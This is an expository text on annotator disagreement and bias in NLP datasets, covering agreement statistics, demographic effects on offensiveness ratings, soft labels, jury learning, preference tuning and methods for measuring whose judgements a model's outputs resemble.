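Dₒ is the observed disagreement. For numerical ratings, it is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same item. Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance, which is the same average over pairs drawn from all the ratings, regardless of item. Alpha is 1 if annotators agree perfectly, about 0 if two ratings of the same item are no more alike than two ratings picked at random, and below 0 if they are less alike.

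If we instead compare one person from each group, one might rate the three comments 1, 2 and 4, and the other 4, 2 and 1. The squared differences are 9, 0 and 9, so Dₒ is 6. The 15 possible pairs among the six ratings have an average squared difference of about 3.7, so alpha is about −0.6. Yet both people may have read every word, and both might give exactly the same ratings next week. Alpha doesn't measure that care or consistency, because it only compares different people's ratings.

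A high alpha doesn't guarantee good annotations either. Annotators who all rate comments by counting swear words will agree closely but miss every insult that contains none.

The average of several ratings can be fairly reliable even when alpha is low. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* introduced the POPQUORN dataset, in which alpha was 0.29 for offensiveness and 0.43 for politeness. The averaged offensiveness ratings still correlated at 0.67 with scores that an earlier project had obtained for the same comments by another method. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of an average of *n* ratings as *n*α / (1 + (*n* − 1)α), if alpha stands for the reliability of one rating. For offensiveness in POPQUORN, with an alpha of 0.29 and 8.7 ratings per comment, the estimate is 0.78.

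Difficult categories lower alpha too. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026), 24 linguistics students classified sentences from TED talks by whether they expressed an emotion, judged someone's behaviour or assessed a thing. A single sentence can do more than one of these. The students trained over a semester and still did not reach high agreement, though most were working in a second language and had no time to discuss their disagreements.

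*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) likewise attributes annotation quality mainly to the text and the coding rule. After its analysis controlled for differences between 15 tasks, neither crowd workers' characteristics nor the time they spent predicted how well they agreed with the study's human coding.

### Beliefs, backgrounds and offence

Alpha measures how much people disagree, but not who disagrees or about what. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, designed two studies in the United States to find out. In one, 641 people rated how offensive and how racist the same 15 posts were. Five posts contained harmless swearing, such as a complaint about mosquito bites. Five were in African American English, a set of dialects common among Black Americans. The other five expressed prejudice against Black people, for example by asking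 "Where is white history month?" The participants then answered questions about seven attitudes, including their views on free speech and tradition. One scale measured racist beliefs, such as denying that racial inequality exists.

Beliefs mattered most for the prejudiced posts. The higher people scored on the racist-beliefs scale, the less offensive they found these posts (correlation −0.51). The scale accounts for about 26% of the variation between people, which is the square of the correlation. The difference between racial groups was much smaller. Black participants rated the posts 3.85 out of 5 on average and white participants 3.59.

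The evidence on dialect is weaker. People with more racist beliefs were more likely to call the dialect posts racist, but the correlation was only 0.09, accounting for less than 1% of the variation. Black and white participants did not differ detectably in how offensive they found these posts. In the other study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six annotators for each post, and conservatives rated the dialect posts as more offensive and more racist than liberals did. But some of those posts also contained swearing or slurs, and the researchers did not show the same sentence in two dialects. Dialect is a plausible example of a cue that should not matter, but these studies cannot separate its effect from that of everything else in the posts.

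*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* describes POPQUORN, a dataset that covers more ordinary material and a broader sample of people. It contains 45,000 annotations from 1,484 people whose sex, age and race match the US population. For the offensiveness task, 262 people each rated 50 Reddit comments on a scale from 1 to 5. Black annotators rated the same comment 0.18 points higher than Asian annotators did, and Hispanic annotators rated it 0.41 lower. People aged 60 to 64 rated it 0.31 higher than those aged 18 to 25. Men's and women's ratings did not differ. When rating the politeness of emails, people with a degree gave ratings about 0.14 lower than those who had finished only high school.

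The paper also compared each racial group's average ratings with the earlier scores for the same comments. The correlation was 0.66 for White annotators and about 0.4 for Black and Asian annotators, and the researchers concluded that the earlier dataset might largely reflect White people's views. Much of this gap could come from group size, because White annotators supply most of the ratings in a sample that mirrors the US population. If six White annotators and one Black annotator rate a typical comment, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the White average a reliability of 0.71 and the single Black rating 0.29. The extra noise in the single rating would then reduce a correlation of 0.66 to about 0.42, even if both groups held the same views.

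A later reanalysis casts doubt on the group shifts as well. The original analysis allowed for differences between comments but had no term for each annotator's severity. Since every person rated 50 comments, a few unusually severe people can make their whole group look severe. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) gave each annotator a separate baseline, and no demographic shift remained in POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings. Two interactions did remain. Hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger ones', and differences between men and women depended on how many people a comment named. The method, which Maurer and colleagues call conservative, pushes small, uncertain effects towards zero, so modest group shifts may still exist.

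One POPQUORN comment looks much like the worked example. Annotators over 60 generally rated comments as more offensive, but Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, found the reverse for "Women's studies is dumb though, stop defending your degree?" Annotators under 30 rated it 5, and most of those aged 50 and over rated it 1. The comment contains no slur, which would fit the finding that older people respond more to openly hateful words. But only a handful of people rated it, and one annotator in their early fifties also gave it a 5. Average differences between groups are also unstable. In the 1,000 ratings that Mehrotra and colleagues sampled, men gave higher average offensiveness ratings than women (1.77 against 1.58), but this gap does not appear in the full dataset.

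Annotator bias is hard to measure partly because annotators in most datasets see different items. In another dataset that Maurer and colleagues analysed, Hindu annotators happened to receive more items with slang and misspellings, which they tended to rate as not hateful, so they seemed to react differently to such language. DICES avoids this problem because all 123 raters judged the same 350 conversations. They answered 16 questions about harm, unfair bias, misinformation and the like, and a conversation counted as unsafe for a rater who answered "yes" to any of them.

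After removing the 19 careless raters, Aroyo and colleagues compared the majority's label with that of an in-house safety expert. The labels differed on 34% of the conversations. Only the expert called the conversation unsafe in 30% of cases, and only the majority did in 4%. With 104 raters, individual mistakes are unlikely to explain this imbalance. The experts may have been stricter because they also write the guidelines that define safety for the company.

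*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) analysed eight datasets, including DICES, which has some raters from India. Knowing annotators' age, gender and, where available, ethnicity reduced the unexplained differences in their severity by about 5% on average. Knowing their cultural region reduced them by about the same amount. Almost all of the variation in severity was therefore between people in the same demographic group or cultural region.

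Differences were sharper on particular items. Saakyan and colleagues sorted countries into four groups by how traditional or secular their values are and whether those values stress survival or self-expression. In most of the datasets, roughly 10% of items were judged unsafe by exactly one group. All five annotators from one group found a post attacking the Catholic Church harmful, while none of the eight from a more secular group did. A post praising Uganda for fighting homosexuality offended 11 of 15 annotators in one group and one of five in another. Some of these items are probably chance results, because a group needed only three votes to count. Under a stricter threshold, the share fell to about 3%.

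### Groups and individuals

A real difference between groups can be nearly useless for predicting one person's rating. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) reports that women saw more safety problems in images than men did, with a probability of 0.55. This means that a randomly chosen woman would give a higher score than a randomly chosen man about 55% of the time. The average score from several hundred women would still probably be higher than the average from as many men.

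The ecological fallacy is inferring an individual's behaviour from their group's average. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested how much group membership improves a program's predictions when the program already accounts for each individual. They trained a program to predict which comments each of 5,002 annotators would call toxic, with a separate component for each person. They then added components for groups, such as one for all women. As a control, they assigned people to groups at random.

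The real groups did no better than the random ones. On a score from 0 to 100 that counts both false alarms and missed cases, predictions for women scored 62.2 without group components, 62.3 with the real groups and 62.4 with the random ones. Group membership had little room to improve the predictions, because the program had already learned from each person's own ratings. If Priya's ratings already show that she finds pet names offensive, adding the fact that she is a woman helps little.

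Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, removed that advantage. They trained the language model Llama 3 8B on ratings by 2,614 people across five tasks, including those from POPQUORN and DICES. They gave one version only the text, and gave others the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or an identification number, as well. For annotators whose ratings were in the training data, the demographic details improved predictions a little and the identification number improved them much more. For new annotators, neither made a noticeable difference.

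The researchers then found that most of the apparent gain from demographics came from people with a combination of attributes that nobody else in the test set shared. If a project has only one Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her. The model had learned her individual rating habits, and could not use them to predict the ratings of another person who fitted the description. *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (2024) also found that demographics helped somewhat, but that a model could predict people's ratings well without them, from information such as their past ratings and survey answers.

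These results count against assuming that one woman on a panel represents women's views, and against guessing someone's labels from a form they filled in. Who is on the panel can still matter, because gold labels carry the tendencies its members share. A group shift of 0.18 is almost no help in predicting one annotator's labels, but it changes the label of every comment whose average it moves across the cut-off.

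Demographics can also have a large effect on a small group's labels while explaining little of the total variation. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), differences between tweets made up 92% of the variation in labels for sexism, and demographics and error made up the other 8%. Yet the odds of an annotator from Africa calling a tweet sexist were only 0.06 times those of the comparison group.

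The prediction studies also used mostly general material. Orlikowski and colleagues expected that groups would have mattered more in their 2023 experiment if the comments had been about those groups. They also point out that single attributes may be too coarse, since being a man can mean different things depending on a person's education. Demographics may also predict so poorly because people of the same age and race hold different beliefs, as the results of Sap and colleagues suggest.

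### Annotators on their own standpoint

Interviews with annotators can reveal more about their judgements than a form records. *How Data Workers Shape Datasets* (2025) draws on interviews with and observation of freelance and outsourced workers who collect and label images. The study found that these workers, who often have to classify people's identities or clothing, bring their own perspectives to these decisions in ways that go beyond correct and incorrect answers. Social biases can follow when a client's instructions don't address this. A client might ask for pictures of "formal dress" without saying which country's.

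In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) made such reflection part of the labelling, a practice they call reflexive annotating. Thirty crowd workers first described their ethnicity, gender and ability, and how these had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for a luxury beauty product. Finally, they highlighted the passages that had influenced them, tagged each with the parts of their identity that seemed relevant, and explained why. Five also gave interviews.

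The same person often judged the two texts from different standpoints. One Black woman objected to the job advertisement as a woman and to the beauty advertisement as a Black person, because it seemed to treat darker skin as inferior. A fixed demographic record would describe her the same way both times, which may partly explain why such records predict labels so badly. People could also read the same sentence in opposite ways. One woman wrote that the beauty advertisement's promise of "flawless fairness" made her feel good because she was unhappy with her skin, while another took it to mean that she was not pretty enough.

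Some workers also described the limits of their own experience. One admitted to overlooking the needs of disabled people because she had no experience of disability. A man who had never faced discrimination in hiring said he could easily imagine how it would feel. Such accounts show how people understand their own judgements, but not necessarily what caused them. The researchers had asked about identity before fairness and chosen texts full of cues about gender, which may have influenced the answers. The tags could also be unreliable. One worker wrote about people on low incomes who could not afford luxury products, then tagged the comment "gender".

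Reflection takes time and can be unpleasant. The median POPQUORN annotator rated 50 comments in 13 minutes, while the workers in Arzberger and colleagues' study spent an average of 32 minutes on two texts. Some workers found it painful to revisit childhood memories or awkward to acknowledge their advantages. Others disengaged from the exercise, including a man who wrote only "Women" as his explanation.

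It also changed some judgements. One worker described the job advertisement as "very fair", then noticed that its requirement for native English speakers would exclude bilingual people who speak English perfectly. The rating model would count the difference between her two answers as noise, even though she had thought harder about the second.

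## How annotators' judgements pass into a model

Suppose ten annotators label the comment "Calm down, love, it's only a game". Seven come from the group that hears it as harmless, and they label it inoffensive. The other three come from the group that hears it as patronising, and they label it offensive. The project follows the majority, so the comment enters the training data with the gold label "not offensive" and no record that 30% of the panel objected.

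A group's view can also weaken or disappear before the vote, when the project team chooses comments, recruits annotators and writes instructions, or after the vote, when engineers train the model and build a product around it.

### Before the vote

If a project collects comments by searching for swear words, annotators never see a comment like "Calm down, love". The classifier then gets no examples of politely worded condescension, however the annotators would have labelled it.

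Recruitment affects how many people on the panel would object. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) describes work by Patton and colleagues on gang-related tweets, in which people from the communities concerned drew on their own experience and labelled tweets differently from graduate students. Few such people work on the platforms where projects hire annotators, so they would usually be outvoted.

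Instructions can remove a view even when people who hold it are on the panel. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) lists questions that a project might ask, including "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common form of preference alignment.) The three objectors could truthfully answer no, because they know that most people hear the phrase as harmless. The vote would then be ten to none, and nobody looking at the data could tell that the panel disagreed.

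### Majority votes over many comments

If the same ten people label every comment, the seven win whenever the two groups split. Most projects instead give different comments to different people. Suppose 30% of a large pool would flag comments like this one, and each comment goes to five people at random. The probability that at least three of them flag it is

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.16

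Out of 100 nearly identical comments, about 16 will be labelled "offensive" and 84 will not. The gold labels are inconsistent even though every annotator was consistent, and Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues point out that such inconsistency adds noise to training. A classifier trained on these labels will give such comments a probability of about 16%, roughly half the real share of objectors.

*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, describes majority voting as a main source of demographic discrimination and says that such voting typically defaults to a Western, White, male perspective. The arithmetic supports the more general claim that voting favours whichever view is most common on the panel.

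### Training on the disagreement

Engineers can keep the 30% by training on a soft label, which is the full distribution of annotators' answers instead of only the most common one. As in the film-review example, training adjusts the weights according to the gap between the label and the classifier's probability. If the classifier starts at 0.5 for "offensive", a gold label of 0 leaves a gap of −0.5, and training keeps lowering the probability toward zero. With a soft label of 0.3, the gap is only −0.2, and training stops lowering the probability when it reaches 0.3.

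Using the ten answers as ten separate training examples has the same effect on average, because the seven that pull toward 0 and the three that pull toward 1 balance at 0.3. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) shows that this also holds when the program draws one annotator's answer at random on each pass through the data.

In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) compared soft labels with majority labels on POPQUORN's politeness ratings, ambiguous photographs, and pairs of sentences where annotators judged whether one followed from the other. Soft labels raised accuracy on the sentence pairs from 51.8% to 55.3% and made no detectable difference on the other two tasks. They also brought the predicted distributions closer to the annotators'. The paper reports an average improvement of 32%, but its table shows an improvement that large only for the photographs,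 compared with 16% for politeness and 13% for the sentence pairs. On the sentence pairs, the correlation between the model's uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement rose from 0.13 to 0.28, which is still weak.

*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) cites a large 2025 comparison in which soft labels and separate examples both beat more complicated methods. It adds that such tests measure how well a model's distribution matches people's, not whether the resulting decisions are good. A classifier might correctly predict that 30% of people would object to "Calm down, love", but a forum that removes comments above 50% would still leave it up. The soft label also omits who objected, and it would be the same if those objections had been misclicks.

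Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues built a model that processes each text once, then predicts each annotator's label with a small output layer trained only on that person's labels. They tested it on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech, and took the majority vote of the 18 predictions as the final label. The model's F1 score, which reflects both false alarms and missed cases, was 59.5 out of 100, compared with 57.3 for a model trained on majority labels. Results were mixed on a dataset about emotions, where some of the 82 annotators had never used a particular label, so their output layers had no examples of it to learn from.

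A better score doesn't mean that minority views reached the output, because the researchers scored the final labels against the majority's, and the model chose those labels by a vote among its separate predictions. It found 60% of the posts that the majority had called hateful, while the ordinary model found 69%, so its advantage came from fewer false alarms. It labelled "It's OK to be a Nazi!!" as not hateful, although all the annotators who saw that post had called it hateful. The separate predictions are more useful before the vote, because their spread tracked the annotators' disagreement better than standard measures of uncertainty did. A forum could use that spread to send contested comments to a human moderator.

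### Choosing the jury

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) make the choice of panel explicit. They note that a classifier can favour the largest group even without a majority vote, because predicting that group's ratings well reduces total error the most. Their system predicts how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment. The person running it specifies a jury of twelve by characteristics such as gender, race or politics. The system then draws matching annotators at random and averages their predicted ratings. It repeats the draw many times and uses the median jury's result.

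Suppose people like the three objectors would rate "Calm down, love" at 3 on the system's scale of 0 to 4, and people like the other seven would rate it at 0. A jury of twelve with four seats for the objectors' group averages 1.0, and one with five averages 1.25. If the forum flags anything above 1, only the second jury would flag the comment. The system can search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision, so a moderator can see how much the decision depends on who is judging.

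Gordon and colleagues trained their jury learning system on 107,620 comments with five ratings each. On unseen comments, its predictions of individual ratings were wrong by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier. A version given annotators' groups but not their identities was wrong by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from information about the individual annotator. The standard classifier's average error was much higher for Black annotators (1.12) than for Asian annotators (0.83), and jury learning nearly closed that gap (0.65 and 0.62).

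The researchers then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. The 16 usable juries had 2.9 times the dataset's share of non-White people, and their verdicts differed from a standard classifier's on 14% of comments. Some of that difference may come from using a different program rather than a different jury. We also can't tell from the difference whether the juries' verdicts were better, because people disagree about these comments and the juries were meant to supply the standard.

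A jury can also include only simulated versions of people who have already rated comments. Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographic details barely improve such models' predictions of new people's ratings. If a dataset contains few Black women, giving Black women more seats on the jury mostly adds weight to the rating habits of those few annotators.

Later work has made it easier to predict each annotator's labels separately. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition that year in which entrants had to predict both the distribution of labels and each annotator's own label. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) put labelled examples in a large language model's prompt. The model could predict individual annotators' labels effectively, and combining those predictions gave competitive label distributions.

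### Learning the annotator instead of the task

A model can score well by picking up the habits of the people who made its data. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) showed this with BERT, an early language model, on datasets whose annotators had written the examples. On one set of science questions, 24% of which came from a single person, BERT's accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% when it was given an ID for each question's author. It could often recognise the most prolific author from the text alone.

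Geva and colleagues then tested the model on questions by small groups of people whose work was absent from the training data. Each time, accuracy was lower than on a random selection of questions, by up to 23 points. To check whether some people had written harder questions, the researchers moved a small share of a prolific writer's questions into the training data. Accuracy on that writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points in two of the three datasets, so unfamiliar style was a large part of the problem. The third dataset, with about 400,000 examples by 380 people, showed little of this effect.

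Annotators who only label other people's text leave no writing style in it, but a model can still pick up their scoring habits if they label different material. Suppose Ruth, the annotator who gives nearly everything a high score, gets all the football comments. A classifier may learn to treat football words as offensive, and it will look accurate if Ruth also labelled the football comments in the test set. Geva and colleagues recommend using different annotators for training and testing, which would expose the mistake.

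### The text a language model starts from

A classifier gets most of its bias from its labels, but a language model learns from text by millions of people before any rater sees its answers. Murray-Rust and colleagues describe a language model as having five layers: the corpus, tuning, the system prompt, the application and the conversation. Each layer modifies what it inherits from the one before, but does not always hide it.

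People's choices affect even the corpus a model is trained on. The makers of C4, a large collection of web text, tried to filter out harmful content, but Murray-Rust and colleagues report that the filter also removed text in African American English and LGBTQ text.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled documents from the training data of three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and used other language models to classify each as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

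| Training data | Share with a political lean | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|
| Text for base models | 5.4% on average | 1.7 to 2.6 |
| OLMo 3's instruction data | 2.6% | 6.3 |
| OLMo 3's preference data | 2.3% | 4.5 |

The later training data therefore had less political material, but that material was more one-sided. The language models used to measure this may have a lean of their own, so the researchers checked them against human labels. A separate count based on the known leanings of news outlets showed a lean in the same direction in three of the four collections of text for base models.

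Ceron and colleagues scored the data and the models on eight issues, such as migration and the welfare state. For the data, they took the number of documents supporting a policy, subtracted the number opposing it, and divided by the total, so 60 for and 40 against gives 0.2. For the models, they collected 2,160 answers to each of 239 political statements, varying the wording and instructions. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.88 on average. In OLMo 3, the correlation was already above 0.9 in the base model.

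This suggests that preference raters did not create OLMo 3's political lean, although later training may have strengthened it. It is weaker evidence that each model got its lean from its own corpus. The four base-model corpora correlated with one another at 0.96, so a model would probably match a corpus it had never seen almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues say their results do not establish causation. Retraining a model on text with a different political balance would be a better test.

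### Preference tuning

Preference tuning can shrink a minority view much as a majority vote does. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether "Calm down, love" was rude. Answer A calls it friendly, answer B calls it patronising, and seven of ten raters prefer A. Developers often use such choices to train a reward model, a program that scores answers. In the usual formula, a 70–30 preference gives A a score about 0.85 higher than B's, which is ln(0.7/0.3). Further training pushes the chatbot toward high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving away from its earlier behaviour. If A and B were equally likely before, the best trade-off makes A more likely than B by a factor of

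(0.7/0.3)^(1/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 1, the factor is 2.3 and the 70–30 split survives. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the factor is nearly 4,800. Training may stop well before that point, but a technical setting can still reduce a 30% minority to almost nothing.

Whether this is a fault, and what counts as rater bias, depends on the raters' role. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Under extension, raters stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every answer themselves. Under evidence, raters help the designers find out either a fact or what a community thinks. Under authority, raters decide on the public's behalf.

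| Role | What counts as bias | The three votes against "Calm down, love" |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Departing from the designers' judgement | Mistakes, if the designers think pet names are harmless |
| Evidence about a fact | Departing from the truth | Possibly the best evidence, if the three know something the others don't |
| Evidence about a community | Recruiting raters who misrepresent the community | Part of the answer, which is that 30% object |
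| Authority | Selecting raters unfairly or overriding them | Legitimate votes that lost |

When OpenAI's researchers trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-tuned model, in 2022, they described using annotators as stand-ins for themselves. They wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they marked down applicants for rating work who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. This screening is sensible when annotators are meant to stand in for the designers, but it would badly bias a panel meant to represent the public.

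That year, Anthropic's researchers instead let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement. Coyne classes this approach as evidence, but places jury learning under authority because its verdicts depend on who deserves a seat on the jury.

The roles also call for different panels. Raters who are meant to show what a community thinks should roughly match its make-up. For raters who judge whether an answer could harm someone, a wide range of experience matters more than exact proportions, because people in different situations notice different harms. A panel with authority needs to be random or representative, and the designers must agree to be bound by it. Majority rule is a natural starting point for such a panel, and Coyne notes that it is easier to justify when the losing side can win on other questions. That justification is weaker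 if the three objectors lose every vote.

For offensiveness, Coyne recommends treating raters' answers as evidence about the community, and would therefore keep the percentage who find something offensive instead of reducing it to yes or no. Developers often leave the raters' role unclear. InstructGPT's raters had to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without being told whose idea of harm to apply. One rater might follow company policy and another their own conscience, and their disagreement would look like bias although they were answering different questions. A company can also present its raters as independent while selecting those who agree with it, which makes it seem less responsible for the result than it is.

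### After training

The remaining layers can change a model's lean without changing its weights. One is the system prompt, the instructions a company places before each conversation. Murray-Rust and colleagues report that system prompts recovered from running products specify identity, values and communication style, and that most platforms tell their models to conceal these prompts. The application adds its own framing. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite an audit by Bućan and colleagues (2026) in which framing explained about 90% of the variation in models' answers to a political questionnaire. During the conversation, users can steer a model's political answers or use "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around developers' limits.

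To find where a bias enters, an auditor has to change one layer, for example by removing the system prompt, and keep the others fixed. Open models such as OLMo 3 allow this, but most commercial chatbots don't.

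## Whose judgements a model's outputs resemble

To measure whose judgements a model's labels resemble, researchers must decide what counts as a close match. They might compare labelling habits topic by topic, correlate the model's ratings with a group's averages, or measure the distance between two whole sets of ratings. These methods can give different results for the same labels.

### Fingerprints

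Cambo and Gergle tried annotator fingerprinting, their method for comparing the labelling habits of people and models, on about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. A pool of 3,591 crowd workers had rated them from −2 (very toxic) to 2 (very healthy), with ten people rating each comment. The procedure has five steps:

1. A topic model, which is a program that finds words that tend to occur together, identifies 13 topics and works out how much of each topic every comment contains.
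2. For each annotator, the researchers gather all the comments that the person rated −2 and combine their topic amounts into one column of a table. They do the same for the other four ratings.
3. They lay out the finished table, with 13 rows and five columns, as a single list of 65 numbers.
4. They compare two people's lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the numbers are in the same proportions and 0 if the lists have nothing in common.
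5. A clustering program groups people with similar lists and leaves out anyone who fits no group.

The program found two clusters, of 1,730 and 900 people. They disagreed about comments like one from an argument about acupuncture, in which one editor told another to shut up and called them a racist. The larger cluster rated it −2, and the smaller one rated it 1, which means a healthy contribution. Cambo and Gergle suggest that the larger group cares more about civility and the smaller one about getting the article right, but they say they cannot be certain.

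These clusters scored 0.37 on a measure that approaches 1 when groups are compact and far apart, while groups based on demographics scored below 0.02. The comparison favours the clusters, because the program built them by grouping similar fingerprints. Still, the demographic groups scored so low that knowing someone's gender or age would barely help predict their fingerprint.

Cambo and Gergle then trained simple classifiers on the labels and made fingerprints for them. Classifiers trained on one cluster's labels tended to end up closest to that cluster. When classifiers were trained on everybody's labels, the nearest cluster changed with a setting that controls how closely a classifier fits its training data. So an engineer can change whose judgements a classifier resembles without changing the labels. The classifiers that best predicted the most common label were in a region of the map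 with few human annotators, which may mean that the most common label reflects nobody's judgement very well. Cambo and Gergle treat this as a hypothesis because the map is two-dimensional and can distort distances.

Fingerprints record topics rather than individual comments, so they miss disagreements within a topic. In the football example, the first group rated the three comments 1.4, 2.4 and 4.0, and the second rated them 4.0, 2.4 and 1.4. If the topic model assigns all three comments to football, both groups have the same three ratings for that topic. Their fingerprints would be identical, even though they disagree sharply about the first and third comments.

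### Correlation with a group's average

If people from each group have rated the same items as the model, researchers can average each group's ratings of each item and calculate the correlation between these averages and the model's ratings. The usual measure, Pearson's *r*, is 1 if the two sets of numbers rise together in a straight line, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if one falls in a straight line as the other rises.

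Suppose a model rates the three football comments 2.4, 3.4 and 5.0. Its ratings have a correlation of 1 with the first group's and about −0.97 with the second's, so correlation shows the disagreement that fingerprints missed. But a perfect correlation doesn't guarantee that the ratings match. The model's are all a full point higher than the first group's. A forum that removes everything rated above 3 would remove two of the comments if it used the model's ratings, but only one if it used the first group's.

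### Earth mover's distance

Averages also hide how people within a group disagree. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives the example of a Reddit comment whose writer swears about laws on women's bodies and hopes they get struck down. Four men and four women rated its offensiveness from A (not at all) to E (very). The men chose B, B, C and C, and the women chose A, A, C and E. The table shows these ratings as shares, alongside the probability that the language model Llama 70B gave each option when its prompt named no group.

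| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Women | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Llama 70B | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.01 |

If A to E are scored as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the men and the women both average 0.375. The averages therefore don't show that the men all found the comment mildly or moderately offensive, while the women split between the extremes.

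Earth mover's distance (EMD) treats each set of ratings as piles of earth along the scale. It is the least work that would turn one set of piles into the other, where work is the share of earth moved times the number of steps it travels. To turn the women's ratings into the men's, we move the half at A one step to B, which costs 0.5, and the quarter at E two steps to C, which costs another 0.5. The distance is 1. For two distributions *p* and *q* on a scale with *K* points, the general formula is

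EMD(p, q) = Σₖ |(p₁ + … + pₖ) − (q₁ + … + qₖ)|, summed over k = 1 to K − 1

The largest possible distance is *K* − 1, when everyone in one group chooses the bottom of the scale and everyone in the other chooses the top. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives a similarity score:

s = 1 − EMD/(K − 1)

Comparing the men with the women gives s = 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The same calculation gives Llama 70B 0.76 against the men and 0.64 against the women. The model's output on this comment is closer to the men's ratings, even though both groups have the same average rating and the model rates the comment as more offensive than either group does.

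The score has a weakness when groups differ in size. A model that reproduced the women's distribution exactly would score 1 against all four women together. Against just one of them, it would score 0.625 if she had answered A or C and 0.375 if she had answered E, which averages 0.56 over the four women. A perfect model of a group can therefore get a mediocre score if only one member of the group rated each item, and in most datasets the groups with so few raters are minorities.

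### NLPositionality

Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) recruited volunteers for *NLPositionality* through LabintheWild, a website where people take part in experiments to learn about themselves. The volunteers could see how their answers compared with those of AI systems and of people like them. By May 2023, 1,096 people from 87 countries had given 16,299 annotations on 600 items.

Half of the items came from Social Chemistry, a dataset about which behaviour is acceptable. For example, men's average rating of "Telling a woman what to do" amounted to "it's okay", while women's amounted to "it's bad". The other half came from Dynahate, a dataset of possible hate speech. Santy and colleagues averaged each group's ratings and correlated them with the datasets' own labels and with the outputs of five models, including GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

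GPT-4's judgements of social acceptability had a correlation of 0.74 with those of people who had lived longest in English-speaking countries and 0.47 with those of people from Latin America. The correlation was 0.70 for White volunteers, 0.63 for Asian volunteers and 0.57 for Black volunteers. It was 0.69 for people with a college education and 0.59 for those who had not started high school.

The pattern was much weaker for hate speech, where GPT-4's correlation was 0.38 with White volunteers, 0.39 with Asian volunteers and 0.37 with Black volunteers. Perspective API, a widely used tool for scoring toxic comments, had a lower correlation with White volunteers (0.29) than with any other ethnic group. Some of the hate-speech results rest on very little data, such as GPT-4's correlation of 0.75 with people living in Baltic countries, which comes from 14 annotations.

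Santy and colleagues concluded that datasets and models align mostly with Western, White, college-educated and younger people. They also noticed that the datasets aligned with the kinds of people who had labelled them. For example, Social Chemistry's annotators were largely White, college-educated and American, and its labels had a correlation of 0.76 with the judgements of people from English-speaking countries. We would expect this if annotators pass their shared tendencies into a dataset through their labels. However, these groups also supplied most of the study's volunteers, which could separately raise their correlations.

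### Correlations and the number of raters

As with POPQUORN's racial groups, noise in a small group's averages lowers its correlation with anything, including a model that matches its members' views well. In the standard formula, the observed correlation is

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the group's average)

The true correlation is the one that researchers would find with an unlimited number of raters from the group.

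GPT-4's correlation was 0.74 with people from English-speaking countries and 0.47 with people from Latin America. A model that matched both groups equally well could have produced nearly the whole gap, because the first group gave far more ratings per item. To illustrate, this calculation assumes that a single volunteer's rating has a reliability of 0.4 and that GPT-4's true correlation with every group is 0.76. People from English-speaking countries gave 8,289 ratings of the 300 acceptability items, or about 28 per item. The Spearman–Brown formula puts the reliability of their average at 28 × 0.4 / (1 + 27 × 0.4) = 0.95, so the expected correlation is 0.76 × √0.95 = 0.74. People from Latin America gave about one rating per item, so the expected correlation is 0.76 × √0.4 = 0.48.

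The table extends the illustration to other groups. It treats every item as having the group's average number of raters, and at least one.

| Group | Ratings of the 300 items | Correlation in the illustration | GPT-4's actual correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | 8,289 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Latin America | 281 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| White | 3,102 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Asian | 1,160 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
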